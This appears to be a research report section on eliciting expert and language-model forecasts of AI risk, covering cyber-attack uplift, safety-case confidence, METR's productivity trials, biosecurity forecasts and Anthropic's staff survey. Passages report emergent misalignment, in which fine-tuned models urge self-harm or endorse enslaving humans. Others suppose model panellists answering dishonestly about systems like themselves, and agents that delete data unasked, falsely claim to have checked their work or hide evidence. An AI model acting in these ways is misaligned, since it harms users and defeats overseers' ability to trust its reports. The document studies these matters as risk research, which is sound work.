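Experts may find it easier to judge one step in a chain of events than a whole catastrophe. Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, took this approach to a cyberattack by criminals on a large company. Their scenario has six parts: the number of criminal groups, how often each one tries, the chances of success at three steps, and the damage if an attack succeeds. They asked their panel about only one part, the chance that a group successfully creates and deploys malware.

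Professional forecasters in another study had put this chance at 25% for a group without a language model. To estimate how much a model would help, the panel needed a measure of the model's ability. The organisers used Cybench, a set of 40 security puzzles for testing AI models, and measured each puzzle's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it. They picked five puzzles, with times from seven minutes to five and a half hours. For each one, they asked the panel to estimate the criminals' chance of success if that puzzle was the hardest their model could solve.

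The organisers invited 20 specialists to a two-hour online workshop, and seven of them answered all the questions. The organisers later discarded the answers of two people who had misread the question. The participants worked in two groups and followed the IDEA protocol. For each puzzle, they had seven and a half minutes to study it and make an estimate, five minutes for discussion, and two and a half minutes to revise their estimates.

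For the puzzle that had taken the fastest human team 244 minutes, five people's estimates remain.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 55%, 40%, 60% | 35%, 32% |
| After discussion | 60%, 55%, 60% | 33%, 33% |
| Average after discussion | 58% | 33% |

The average of all five final estimates is 48%, which nobody in either group had given. Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together but widened the gap between the two group averages from 18 to 25 percentage points. The groups had already discussed three easier puzzles, so even their first estimates for this one were not fully independent.

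Both groups had the same information and disagreed about what it meant. Group A thought many criminals have limited technical skills, so a model that can solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. Group B thought that real operations are much messier than puzzles and that few people know how to use a model well. Murray and colleagues conclude that more puzzles of this type would not settle the argument. Studies that directly measure how much a model helps people with a realistic task might settle it.

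The disagreement directly affects the final risk estimate. If everything else in the scenario stays the same, raising the chance of success from 25% to 48% multiplies the expected damage by 1.9. Using Group A's average would multiply it by 2.3, and using Group B's by 1.3. With only three people in one group and two in the other, a different mix of participants could easily have changed the combined figure.

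### Models of a whole attack

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) extended this approach to nine complete scenarios. Each scenario's risk model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker, the chance of success and the damage per successful attack. The estimates apply to a given level of ability rather than to a named AI model, which helps them stay useful as models improve. For example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 20% of the Cybench puzzles, while Claude Sonnet 4.5, released later the same year, solved about 60%.

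The work is demanding. The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts. Nine agreed to take part, and they covered only one scenario, a ransomware attack on a small business. That scenario has ten quantities and five levels of AI ability, so a full set of answers is 50 estimates per expert, each with a range and a reason. The experts also had to go through two rounds.

The experts agreed much more about probabilities than about numbers such as how many attackers there would be, partly because a probability can't exceed 100% but a number of attackers has no obvious limit. Small disagreements also grow when the model multiplies the estimates together. An expert whose estimates of the number of attackers, the number of attempts, the chance of success and the damage are all double the true values will overestimate the total by a factor of 16.

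Some answers looked like mistakes. One expert's estimate was a third of the value without AI, which would mean that using a model hindered the attackers. The researchers also checked whether experts whose estimates were far from the group's gave wider ranges, as they might if the disagreement made them less certain. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the experts scored from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. This suggests that some experts gave little thought to their ranges, though it doesn't test accuracy, because the whole group could be wrong.

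The researchers advise against basing decisions on their exact figures, and present the figures as a way for experts to find out where they disagree. This seems right, because nobody has yet checked the totals against real losses and the models leave a good deal out. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a workshop of 22 experts at which participants warned that a few chosen scenarios may cover only a fraction of the risk. The paper also notes that most current models treat their quantities as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others. The nine cyber models partly address this by tying related estimates to the same test scores.

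### Delphi in safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Readers still have to decide how much confidence to place in it. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to express that confidence as the probability that deploying an AI system poses no unacceptable cyber risk. As in conservative Bayesian inference, this confidence is separate from any failure rate stated in the claim.

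Barrett and colleagues took a small piece of a safety case with seven components, all of which have to hold. To be 95% confident in the whole piece, they needed to be 99.3% confident in each component. If the components are independent, their probabilities multiply:

0.993⁷ ≈ 0.952.

Adding up the doubts is more cautious than multiplying the confidences, and seven doubts of 0.7% total 4.9%. If confidence in each of the seven components were 95%, overall confidence would be only 70% by multiplying the confidences and 65% by adding the doubts. An argument with 50 components would need about 99.9% confidence in each to reach about 95% overall.

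Barrett and colleagues propose using a Delphi panel made up entirely of language models to estimate a probability for each component. Outsiders can rerun such a panel and see how it reached its answer, which is hard to do with a developer's private judgement, but the panel can give the same wrong answer every time. No elicitation method in this report has been shown to distinguish 99.3% confidence from 97%, yet that difference in each of the seven components would lower the overall figure from about 95% to about 81%.

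Several separate arguments for the same claim might justify more confidence in it. If two independent arguments each have a 90% chance of being sound, there is only a 1% chance that both are unsound. But Knight and Leveson found coincident errors in separately written programs, which is a reason to doubt that the arguments would be independent, particularly if both rely on the same tests. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether practical methods can reach the confidence needed for the most serious harms.

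### Language models as panellists

Human panels take months to organise, so researchers have a strong incentive to test whether language models can replace them. In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) gave five copies of a model different professional backgrounds, such as malware analyst or compliance officer. Each copy made an estimate and explained it, another copy summarised the answers without naming who gave them, and the panel then revised its estimates.

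Lorenz and Fritz checked such panels against known results by hiding an AI agent's score on a security benchmark and asking a panel to predict it in a single round from the scores of other agents. They did this for three benchmarks. The average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points with GPT-5.1 or Claude Opus 4.1 as the panellists, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the average of the other scores.

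These are good results, but they depend heavily on what the models already knew. When Lorenz and Fritz removed the agent and benchmark names, the correlation between predicted and true scores fell from 0.97 to −0.22 on one benchmark and from 0.92 to −0.40 on another. Panellists can reasonably use background knowledge, but there may be little of it about a new system. On one benchmark, the largest errors came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, and a developer faces the same situation with its most capable new model.

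An average error of five percentage points is also far too large for estimating rare behaviours. It matters little if the true figure is 40%, but it is 5,000 times a rate of 1 in 100,000. The panellists' ranges were too narrow as well, at least if read as near-certain bounds. They contained the true score only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark.

Lorenz and Fritz also repeated the malware workshop with language models. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from Group A's by an average of 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by about 13. The two human groups differed by almost 17. GPT-5.1 was therefore closer to Group A than the other human group was, but this doesn't show which group was right.

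For the ransomware scenario, Murray and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 five professional backgrounds and compared its estimates with those of human experts. Its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but some of its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers or attempts, were up to 70% lower. Together, these differences made the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk more than ten times as high in some cases. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated the exercise, Claude Opus 4.1 predicted larger increases than the human experts for the more capable AI systems, while GPT-5.1 stayed close to them. Whether language models give higher or lower risk estimates than people can therefore depend on the model.

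The panellists' professional backgrounds mattered less than the choice of model. In the first round, panellists with different backgrounds on the same model differed by 2.4 points on average, while panellists with the same background on different models differed by 4.8. After the panellists saw the summary, the difference between backgrounds shrank to 0.5 points, but the difference between models fell only to 4.4. Agreement among five panellists that run on the same model is therefore weak evidence that they are right.

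The panels also did less well on a question outside AI. When Lorenz and Fritz asked how much melting ice sheets would raise sea levels by 2050 under high warming, both models gave about 65 millimetres, roughly half the human experts' estimate of 120. But model panels are cheap enough to run again. When Lorenz and Fritz added later observations to the briefing, GPT-5.1's estimates fell by 11% to 28%, and they did not have to reconvene the 22 ice specialists.

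Jackson and colleagues raise the more basic worry that the models making the estimates are of the same type as the systems whose risks they estimate. If a future model could tell that its answers would affect decisions about systems like itself, it might not answer honestly. They also note that a model's estimates reflect its training data, and that policymakers may not accept a machine's judgement even if it is as good as a person's. Several of them, including Murray, had built cyber models that use such panels, so they are unlikely to be hostile to the idea. Workshop participants still wanted to test it because suitable human experts are so scarce.

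For now, language models seem most useful for testing a questionnaire before human experts see it. A mistake at that stage does little harm, and the models' written reasons can show where a question is unclear.

### How wording changes the answers

Lorenz and Fritz found an unclear question this way. One item in the ransomware scenario concerned the size of a ransom payment. The briefing gave a 30% chance that a victim pays and an average payment of $550,000 when one does. In each panel, four of the five language models multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000, the average over all victims, including those who pay nothing. The question was meant to cover only victims who pay. After Lorenz and Fritz stated this explicitly, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human experts' median.

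Experts also misread questions. In the malware workshop, one participant gave a 75% chance of success for the easiest puzzle, while nobody else went above 35%. After the discussion, that participant lowered the estimate to 30%, and the average of the seven estimates fell from 35% to 28%. Participants also asked how well defended the company was, how long the criminals had, and whether the model could solve the puzzle every time or had done so only once. Each of these details could change an estimate considerably, and some experts had unknowingly made different assumptions about them.

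The order of questions can also affect estimates. The workshop presented the puzzles from easiest to hardest, and some participants felt pushed to raise their estimate each time. Harder puzzles should normally lead to higher estimates, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the order. The organisers could have found out by giving some participants the puzzles in random order.

In the MIT study, the wording of the threshold probably mattered most. The researchers had planned to count any loss above $10 billion as catastrophic, but a pilot with six experts showed that some risks already cause larger losses every year. They raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the level below it at $100 million to $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fit neither level. They acknowledge that small changes to the definitions could move some risks above or below 10%. The number of risks above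 10%, the study's best-known result, is therefore less reliable than it appears.

The researchers deliberately kept the description of "pragmatic" measures short, because a specific spending figure might have anchored the experts' estimates. As a result, one expert could imagine a voluntary code while another imagined strict laws, so a comparison of the two futures mixes the effect of the safeguards with differences in what the experts had in mind. When asked about harm to AI systems themselves, some experts rated harm to the systems and others rated harm to humans. This confusion was bad enough that the researchers left those results out of their main charts.

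Even when the questions are clear, experts can rank a risk differently depending on what they are asked. When Saeri and colleagues asked experts to name the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked eighth of 24, but it ranked twentieth by expected severity. This may be partly because every expert could choose from the full list for the first question, whereas only those who claimed relevant knowledge rated severity.

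The format of the answer matters especially for rare events. An expert who divides 100 points among five levels in whole numbers can't express any probability between 0 and 1%. If they believe that a catastrophe has a 1 in 100,000 chance, they must either call it impossible or overstate its probability a thousandfold. If many experts choose 1% to be cautious, the average will be far too high. Asking for "one in how many?" avoids this, and organisers could give half the panel each format to measure the difference.

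### Harm to society and the behaviour of models

Hardly any of these panels estimated how often an AI system misbehaves. The Forecasting Research Institute asked about deaths and damage. The MIT study included misalignment and deception, but it asked how severe the harm would be, not how often a model would deceive anyone. The cyber panels estimated what criminals could achieve with a model that does what they ask, so their figures would be the same even if the model never acted against a user's wishes. The safety case that Barrett and colleagues examined also concerns what a system can do.

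The test in which language models predicted the benchmark scores of AI agents came closest, because a benchmark score measures how often an agent does something. But these scores measured how often agents completed assigned tasks, which is common and easy to count. They are no guide to how often the same agents would delete a database that nobody had asked them to touch.

An estimate of harm can't be turned into a rate of misbehaviour without further information. Let N be the number of tasks that AI agents carry out over five years, p the share in which an agent takes a certain dangerous step, and h the chance that such a step leads to a catastrophe. The expected number of catastrophes is

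N × p × h.

Suppose that AI agents carry out a trillion tasks. If they take a dangerous step once in 100,000 tasks, and one such step in 50 million leads to a catastrophe, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.2. The expected number is the same if they take the step once in 100 million tasks and one such step in 50,000 leads to a catastrophe. The chance of at least one catastrophe is nearly one in five in both cases, although agents misbehave a thousand times as often in the first.

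A panel could estimate p directly if the organisers asked two separate questions: in how many of a million sessions would a specified agent begin an unrequested deletion, and how often would a person or a monitor stop it in time? A developer could compare the first answer with its own logs for behaviours common enough to appear there.

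## Predictions by AI experts compared with outcomes

The panels' estimates of catastrophe can't be checked yet, but some of AI experts' predictions about smaller matters can. Experts expected AI to help people more than it did in two randomised trials, and they expected much slower progress than occurred on a test of the models' own knowledge. The closest thing to a test of foresight about dangerous behaviour is a survey about a single surprising finding.

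### METR's trial of experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, tested whether AI tools made skilled programmers faster. Sixteen developers worked on 246 real tasks of about two hours each, in large open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years. Before each task, the developer forecast how long it would take with and without AI. In nearly all cases, a simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use AI. When they could, they mostly used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, among the best models in early 2025.

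The researchers also gave 34 experts in economics and 54 in machine learning a detailed description of the trial and asked them to predict its result.

| Source of the estimate | Change in task time when AI was allowed |
|---|---|
| Economics experts | 39% shorter |
| Machine learning experts | 38% shorter |
| Developers, before the tasks | 24% shorter |
| Developers, after the trial | 20% shorter |
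| Trial result | 19% longer |

The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer. The size of the slowdown is quite uncertain, but even the lower end contradicts all four estimates.

The experts' forecasts were reasonable given what they could have read. Two earlier experiments with artificial coding tasks had found time savings of 21% and 56%, and the experts' answers were about halfway between. But Becker and colleagues found evidence that the developers' close knowledge of their projects and the projects' size, which averaged over a million lines of code, both contributed to the slowdown. The experts knew which projects were involved but may have given these factors too little weight. They also had only a modest incentive to think hard. They were usually paid at most $50, and lost 50 cents if their predicted ratio of completion times with and without AI was off by 0.1.

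The developers' mistake is more surprising because they had done the work themselves. They predicted fairly well which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times, whether or not they could use AI. But they misjudged the effect of AI, and weeks of experience hardly changed their minds. To notice the slowdown, a developer would have needed to know how long the same task would have taken without AI, and nobody did any task both ways. Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which might have made it feel faster, but the evidence for this is unclear.

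### The follow-up trial

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. AI shortened tasks by 18% for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% shorter to 9% longer) and by 4% for the new ones (from 15% shorter to 9% longer). Both intervals include zero change.

METR calls these results very weak evidence, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made recruitment harder.

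For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes without AI, and AI halves the time for five of them. AI then saves 25% of the total time. If the developer holds back three of those five tasks, the saving across the seven tasks left in the trial is only 14%.

METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, though it can't say how much more. The experts' forecast of a 38% or 39% time saving was still wrong for the tools they were asked about. But someone who assumed the 19% slowdown would last would probably have made a worse prediction for 2026 than someone who trusted the experts.

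### The survey of 349 technical workers

Surveys don't require people to give up AI, but they again rely on people's perception of its effects, which can be wrong. METR (2026) surveyed 349 programmers, researchers, founders and other technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more value they produced, the medians were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped. For example, a researcher might build an interactive dashboard far faster with AI, even though the project hardly needs one.

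METR did not measure what the respondents produced, so the survey can't show how accurate their estimates were. But METR did look closely at the seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results of the work for two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually keen on AI.

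Respondents also estimated in retrospect that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025. This is close to what the developers in the first trial believed, since a 20% time saving means working 1.25 times as fast. However, the trial, which ran at about that time, found that AI slowed them down. The survey respondents may still have been right about themselves, because the two groups did different work and answered different questions. But their agreement with the developers is only weak support for their estimate, because the developers were wrong.

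METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. Knowing about the earlier trial might have made them more accurate, or they might have overcorrected. METR weakly favours the first explanation. If it is right, telling experts about past errors by people like them may improve their answers, and this would be easy to add to the training that panels already receive.

METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) gives a separate estimate based on records of what an agent did. It estimates time savings of 1.5 to 13 times for seven METR staff on tasks they did with Claude Code in January 2026, and treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain.

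The survey respondents also predicted that AI would multiply the value of their work by 2.5 in March 2027. METR would like to survey them again, which would show whether their predictions match their later impressions. Checking whether those impressions are accurate would require measuring the work itself.

### Biological risk and the virology test

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* includes some forecasts that have already proved wrong and others that may never be checked. The institute asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 superforecasters, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The median expert estimate was 0.3%.

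The participants then considered 13 possible advances in AI and estimated the risk again for each. One advance was a model matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to fix problems in laboratory experiments. The median expert put the risk at 1.5% if that happened.

Most participants did not expect a model to reach this level until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025, a few months after the survey. The typical forecast was therefore at least five years too late. The institute thinks models had probably also reached a second of the 13 advances, strong performance on long questions about creating biological threats.

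The risk estimates are much harder to check, because a year without an epidemic would fit a 1.5% chance almost as well as a 0.3% chance.

The estimates can still be checked for consistency. An expert who puts the risk at 0.3%, but at 1.5% if a model matches the virologists, should raise their estimate to about 1.5% on learning that a model has done so. Some months after o3's result, the institute asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a similar question about 2028. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median answer was again 0.3%, even though the new question also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage.

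These were different samples, so the comparison doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. Some experts may have reasonably decided that a test o3 could pass was a worse guide to danger than they had thought. But if so, the original 1.5% was a poor guide to what experts would believe once the condition was met, which would matter to a developer that had planned its safeguards around that figure.

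The same participants also estimated the risk with safeguards in place. If AI let half of all non-experts make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. This fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders. Nobody can check these estimates unless their conditions are met, and it may be impossible even then.

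### The laboratory trial of novices

A model that can answer virologists' questions may be less useful to a laboratory novice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked without human guidance on tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading language models, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

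The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the language model group and five in the internet group did so.

The institute's 77 forecasters had predicted these success rates before anyone knew the results. The trial's designers had also made their own assumptions, which they used to decide how many participants to recruit.

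| | Internet only | Internet and language models | Second figure divided by first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designers' assumption | 18.8% | 40.4% | 2.1 |
| 17 virologists (median) | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| 30 superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| All 77 forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The forecast for the language model group was clearly too high. At the forecast success rate of 27%, the chance of four or fewer successes among 77 people would have been about one in a million. The forecast for the internet group may have been about right, because a true rate of 12% would produce five or fewer successes about 9% of the time.

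The trial gives much weaker evidence about the ratio between the groups. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, which includes the forecasters' estimate of 2.3. Language models might have doubled a very low success rate without the trial detecting it. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

This weakness resulted from the designers' forecast. They recruited about 75 people per group because that was enough to detect a difference between 18.8% and 40.4%. By the sample-size formula used earlier for rare failures, detecting a doubling from 6.6% would have taken about 320 people per group. Anyone planning a trial of a rare behaviour faces the same risk, because they have to guess the rate to decide how large the trial should be.

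The ranking of the forecasters depends on how they are scored. The superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately and the virologists least accurately, although with such small groups the differences could be due to chance. But the virologists expected the smallest relative benefit from language models, and a later analysis suggests that they may have been right. Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five trial tasks in a statistical model, which estimated that language models multiplied the chance of completing the core tasks by 1.32 (95% range 0.69 to 2.35). The virologists' two medians imply a factor of 1.33. The match could easily be a coincidence, and the researchers chose the analysis after seeing how few people had succeeded. Still, it suggests that the virologists' main error was to overestimate what novices can do in a laboratory, with or without AI.

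The designers also overestimated the difficulty of some tasks and underestimated that of others. They had expected growing cells to be difficult, because people traditionally learn sterile technique from a mentor, but 55% of the internet group managed it. Assembling DNA and producing the virus were much harder than they had expected.

The novices learned from experience better than METR's developers did. Between the second and eighth weeks, novices with language models became less convinced that the models were helping them, while novices without them became more convinced that the models would have helped. The novices may have learned more because they could see themselves failing, while the developers usually finished their tasks and had no sign that anything was wrong.

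After the institute told its forecasters the results, 65 of them answered the question about an outbreak again. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. They also predicted that 7% of a language model group would succeed in a repeat of the trial with 2026 models, and 11% with 2030 models. The prediction for 2026 models is so close to the 2025 result that the forecasters may now be relying too heavily on a single trial.

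### The survey on emergent misalignment

The predictions so far concern what AI can do or how much it helps. A survey about "emergent misalignment" is closer to dangerous behaviour. Researchers had trained language models further on a narrow set of bad examples, such as code with security flaws. The models then misbehaved on unrelated subjects, for instance by encouraging users to harm themselves or saying that AI should enslave humans.

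*Model organisms for emergent misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports that experts who rated how surprising various possible findings would be, before the results were published, considered emergent misalignment highly unexpected. The paper concludes that there is an alarming gap in researchers' understanding of alignment. It does not give the number of experts or their ratings, so it is evidence that the experts were surprised, but it does not show how inaccurate their predictions were.

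Even full ratings would be difficult to score, because an expert who calls a finding "very surprising" hasn't given a probability. Suppose experts had instead given each of 100 possible findings a 5% chance, and five turned out to be true. The experts would be perfectly calibrated, but any of the five findings, published alone, would make them look like poor forecasters. Researchers are also more likely to survey experts about a result that they themselves already found surprising. To find out whether experts are bad at predicting such behaviour, researchers would need their ratings of many findings, including dull ones and ones that turned out to be false.

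There is also some dispute about how surprising the result should have been. A commenter on Turner and Soligo's article points out that GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a chosen set of questions but only 5.7% of a set the researchers had fixed in advance, and thinks that misbehaviour spreads between subjects just as other learned traits do. That may be right, but a result is much easier to explain after one has seen it. Turner and Soligo's experiments make the effect harder to dismiss. By training models on bad medical, financial or sporting advice, they raised the share of misaligned answers to as much as 40%, and they found the effect even in models with half a billion parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

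The survey shows a problem for expert elicitation that good calibration can't solve. The organisers could put emergent misalignment on their list because they had already discovered it. A panel that met a year earlier would probably not have been asked about it, however skilled its members were. In *Finding emergent misalignment*, one of the discoverers says the team was very lucky, because the discovery took several steps, any of which could easily not have happened. Organisers can partly allow for this by asking experts how likely an agent is to do something harmful that isn't on the list, though it's hard to see how anyone would answer that well.

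The survey also provides little evidence about rates in ordinary use. The misaligned models had been through unusual training, and misalignment in 40% of answers is not rare. The experts failed to foresee that a certain kind of training would have this effect at all.

### Whether the errors share a direction

Forecasters overestimated how much AI would help people with real work in the two trials, but underestimated how well it would do on the virology test. Parry and colleagues mention that benchmark results have generally outpaced most forecasters' near-term expectations, so the virology test was not an isolated case.

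Both errors could come from the mistaken belief that a model must be nearly as useful as a virologist to match virologists on a test. Someone who believes this will expect models to take a long time to match virologists, and will then expect a model that has matched them to be a great help in the laboratory. Hong and colleagues also conclude that high scores on knowledge tests may exaggerate how much a model helps with physical experiments. Another possible explanation is that people are worse at judging how fast AI improves than at judging its current state. The virology forecasts looked years ahead, while the trial forecasts concerned tools that already existed.

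There are also very few of these cases. The same institute collected the forecasts for both biological studies, both trials used models from 2025, and surprising results attract more attention than accurate forecasts. A general correction based on these cases, such as halving every estimate of AI's usefulness, would be unwise. The follow-up to METR's trial shows how quickly such a correction could go out of date.

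For rare dangerous behaviours, the evidence doesn't show whether experts' estimates are likely to be too high or too low. The emergent misalignment survey suggests that experts may overlook ways in which a model can go wrong, but the older research on causes of death suggests that people overestimate rare, vivid dangers. An organiser who adjusted a panel's estimates for bias would therefore be guessing whether to raise or lower them.

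### How errors about capability affect estimates of rare behaviour

An error about capability matters less when experts assess an existing agent and can look at its test results than when they forecast the number of incidents two years ahead.

Suppose a panel correctly estimates that agents delete data without permission in 1 of 100,000 tasks, but expects companies to give them only a million tasks in a year. It will forecast ten deletions. If agents improve faster than the panel expected and companies give them 100 million tasks, there will be about 1,000 deletions. The panel would appear to have underestimated the rate of misbehaviour a hundredfold, although it was wrong only about the number of tasks. Organisers can avoid this confusion by asking for the two estimates separately.

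The wording of a forecasting question can also hide what experts got right. In its survey of May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance that this would happen by 2028 and 50% by 2030. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. This did not count because Anthropic had already released them. An expert who had expected the government to intervene that summer would have received no credit for being right about that. Forecasts of incidents with AI agents could have the same problem. If the question is how many agents will "permanently delete" a database, a deletion that an engineer reverses an hour later will not count, although the agent behaved in the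 same way.

The developers wrongly believed that AI had saved them time, but users could still be good at reporting accidents, because noticing a deleted database doesn't require guessing what would have happened without AI. The developers' mistake is more worrying for failures that are hard to notice, such as an agent falsely claiming to have checked its work. These failures give users no more sign of trouble than the developers had that they were working more slowly.

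The trials also show roughly how large experts' errors can be under fairly good conditions. The forecasters in the laboratory study were off by a factor of about five for the language model group. An error of that size would be acceptable for a behaviour whose rate could be anywhere from 1 in 1,000 tasks to 1 in 10 million. But those forecasters had a precise description of the tasks, and a success rate can't exceed 100%, which limits how much they could overestimate it. The study provides no evidence that the same people could estimate a rate of 1 in 100,000 to within a factor of five.

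METR may already have the data for a more direct test. Its survey of technical workers asked what permissions they give their AI tools, how they review the work, and whether the tools had ever taken harmful actions and tried to hide the evidence. METR has not yet analysed these answers, so it could first ask a panel of experts to predict how many respondents had seen such behaviour and how that number varies with the permissions they gave. The panel would be predicting what users report, and users may report much less misbehaviour than occurred. Even so, experts would be predicting how AI systems misbehave in ordinary work before anyone knew the answer, which is rare.

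## Surveys of developers' own staff

A developer's employees can use a new AI model at work before anyone outside the company. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, based mainly on a survey of 16 of its employees. The survey was about a dangerous capability and provides no evidence about how often a model misbehaves, but a staff survey about rare misbehaviour could go wrong in many of the same ways.

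### Why the decision depended on a survey

Anthropic set a capability threshold (a level of ability at which a developer says it will apply stronger safeguards) for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher. It worried that such a model might speed up AI development so much that the company's methods of assessing and reducing risk could not keep up. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6 explains how the company decided that the model had not crossed this threshold.

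Anthropic had built automated research tasks for this purpose. A model that failed most of them clearly couldn't do a researcher's job, but Opus 4.6 passed most of them.

| Task | Opus 4.6 | Level Anthropic had set |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code (best result, standard software) | 190 times | 100 times |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34 times | 4 times |
| Suite of small research projects | 0.612 | 0.6 |
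| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar language (complex tests) | 66% | 90% |

Passing the tasks did not show that the model could replace a researcher, because they were self-contained and had clear scores, while a researcher may spend weeks on a vague problem. Anthropic also examined how its staff used the model, and found that it failed many real tasks that would have been straightforward for an entry-level researcher. Even so, the company says its conclusion rested primarily on the survey, and calls the case more tenuous than for any previous model.

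If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to explain the risks of the model pursuing misaligned goals and how the company had reduced them. Anthropic was unsure whether the model had crossed it and chose to publish a report on those risks anyway, which made the answer less important.

### The question and the answers

Anthropic surveyed staff on whether Opus 4.6 had a better than even chance of becoming a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given improvements to its tools and scaffolding (the software around a model). Previous surveys had focused on heavy users. This one included people from general research channels and infrastructure roles, because heavy users' work may be unusually easy to automate. Anthropic acknowledged that some of these respondents may lack the substantial experience with a model needed to have an informed opinion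 of it.

Eleven of the 16 said a replacement was unlikely. Three said it was likely with the improvements, and two said it was already possible. Several of these five had given other answers that were inconsistent with this, for example that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic contacted all five and reported that they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) then stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold.

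But one of them had never said that a replacement was unlikely. Anthropic told METR that this person had clearly been answering a different question. That may well be true, but the person still hadn't answered "unlikely". An accurate summary would have been that 15 people considered a replacement unlikely after the follow-up and one answer was missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct this in its report.

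The original answers are also hard to interpret because Anthropic had not decided in advance how many affirmative answers would be too many. It said only that it would broadly expect many, from most or all parts of the company, if a model had really crossed the threshold. Five of the 16 answers (31%) were affirmative, and it is unclear whether that counts as "many". For a random sample of that size, the 95% confidence interval would run from 11% to 59%.

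The question also combined an assessment of the model with a forecast of what engineers would build around it. An employee could answer "unlikely" because they thought the model was too weak, or because they thought it was strong enough but the tools would take six months to build.

### METR's review

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examines Anthropic's argument that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR saw the non-public questions from Anthropic's staff survey, under terms that also allowed Anthropic to veto publication of the review. METR graded each problem it found as minor, significant or critical, and graded none as critical.

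One significant problem was the range of possible answers. The lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so an employee who thought the chance was 1 in 1,000 had to give the same answer as one who thought it was 49%. Only the first belief would support a rating of "very low".

Another significant problem, in METR's view, was that the respondents were probably not well calibrated, since its own trial had found that experienced developers misjudged how AI affected their work. METR was especially sceptical that people who hadn't spent much time with a model could judge the most it could do with the best tools.

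The survey's framing suggested a particular answer. Its title named the safeguard level at stake, and its opening described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level in or out. The key question was in a table labelled as covering capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", so anyone who read the label knew what their employer expected. Employees may also have had a financial interest in the answer. METR rated the framing as a minor problem, which seems a little lenient for the label.

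Another minor problem was that Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied a higher risk. Contacting them was reasonable, given how inconsistent some of their answers were, but checking only the higher-risk answers can bias the result even if every conversation is fair. METR had no reason to think that anyone had strongly pressured these people, but it had seen only summaries of the conversations.

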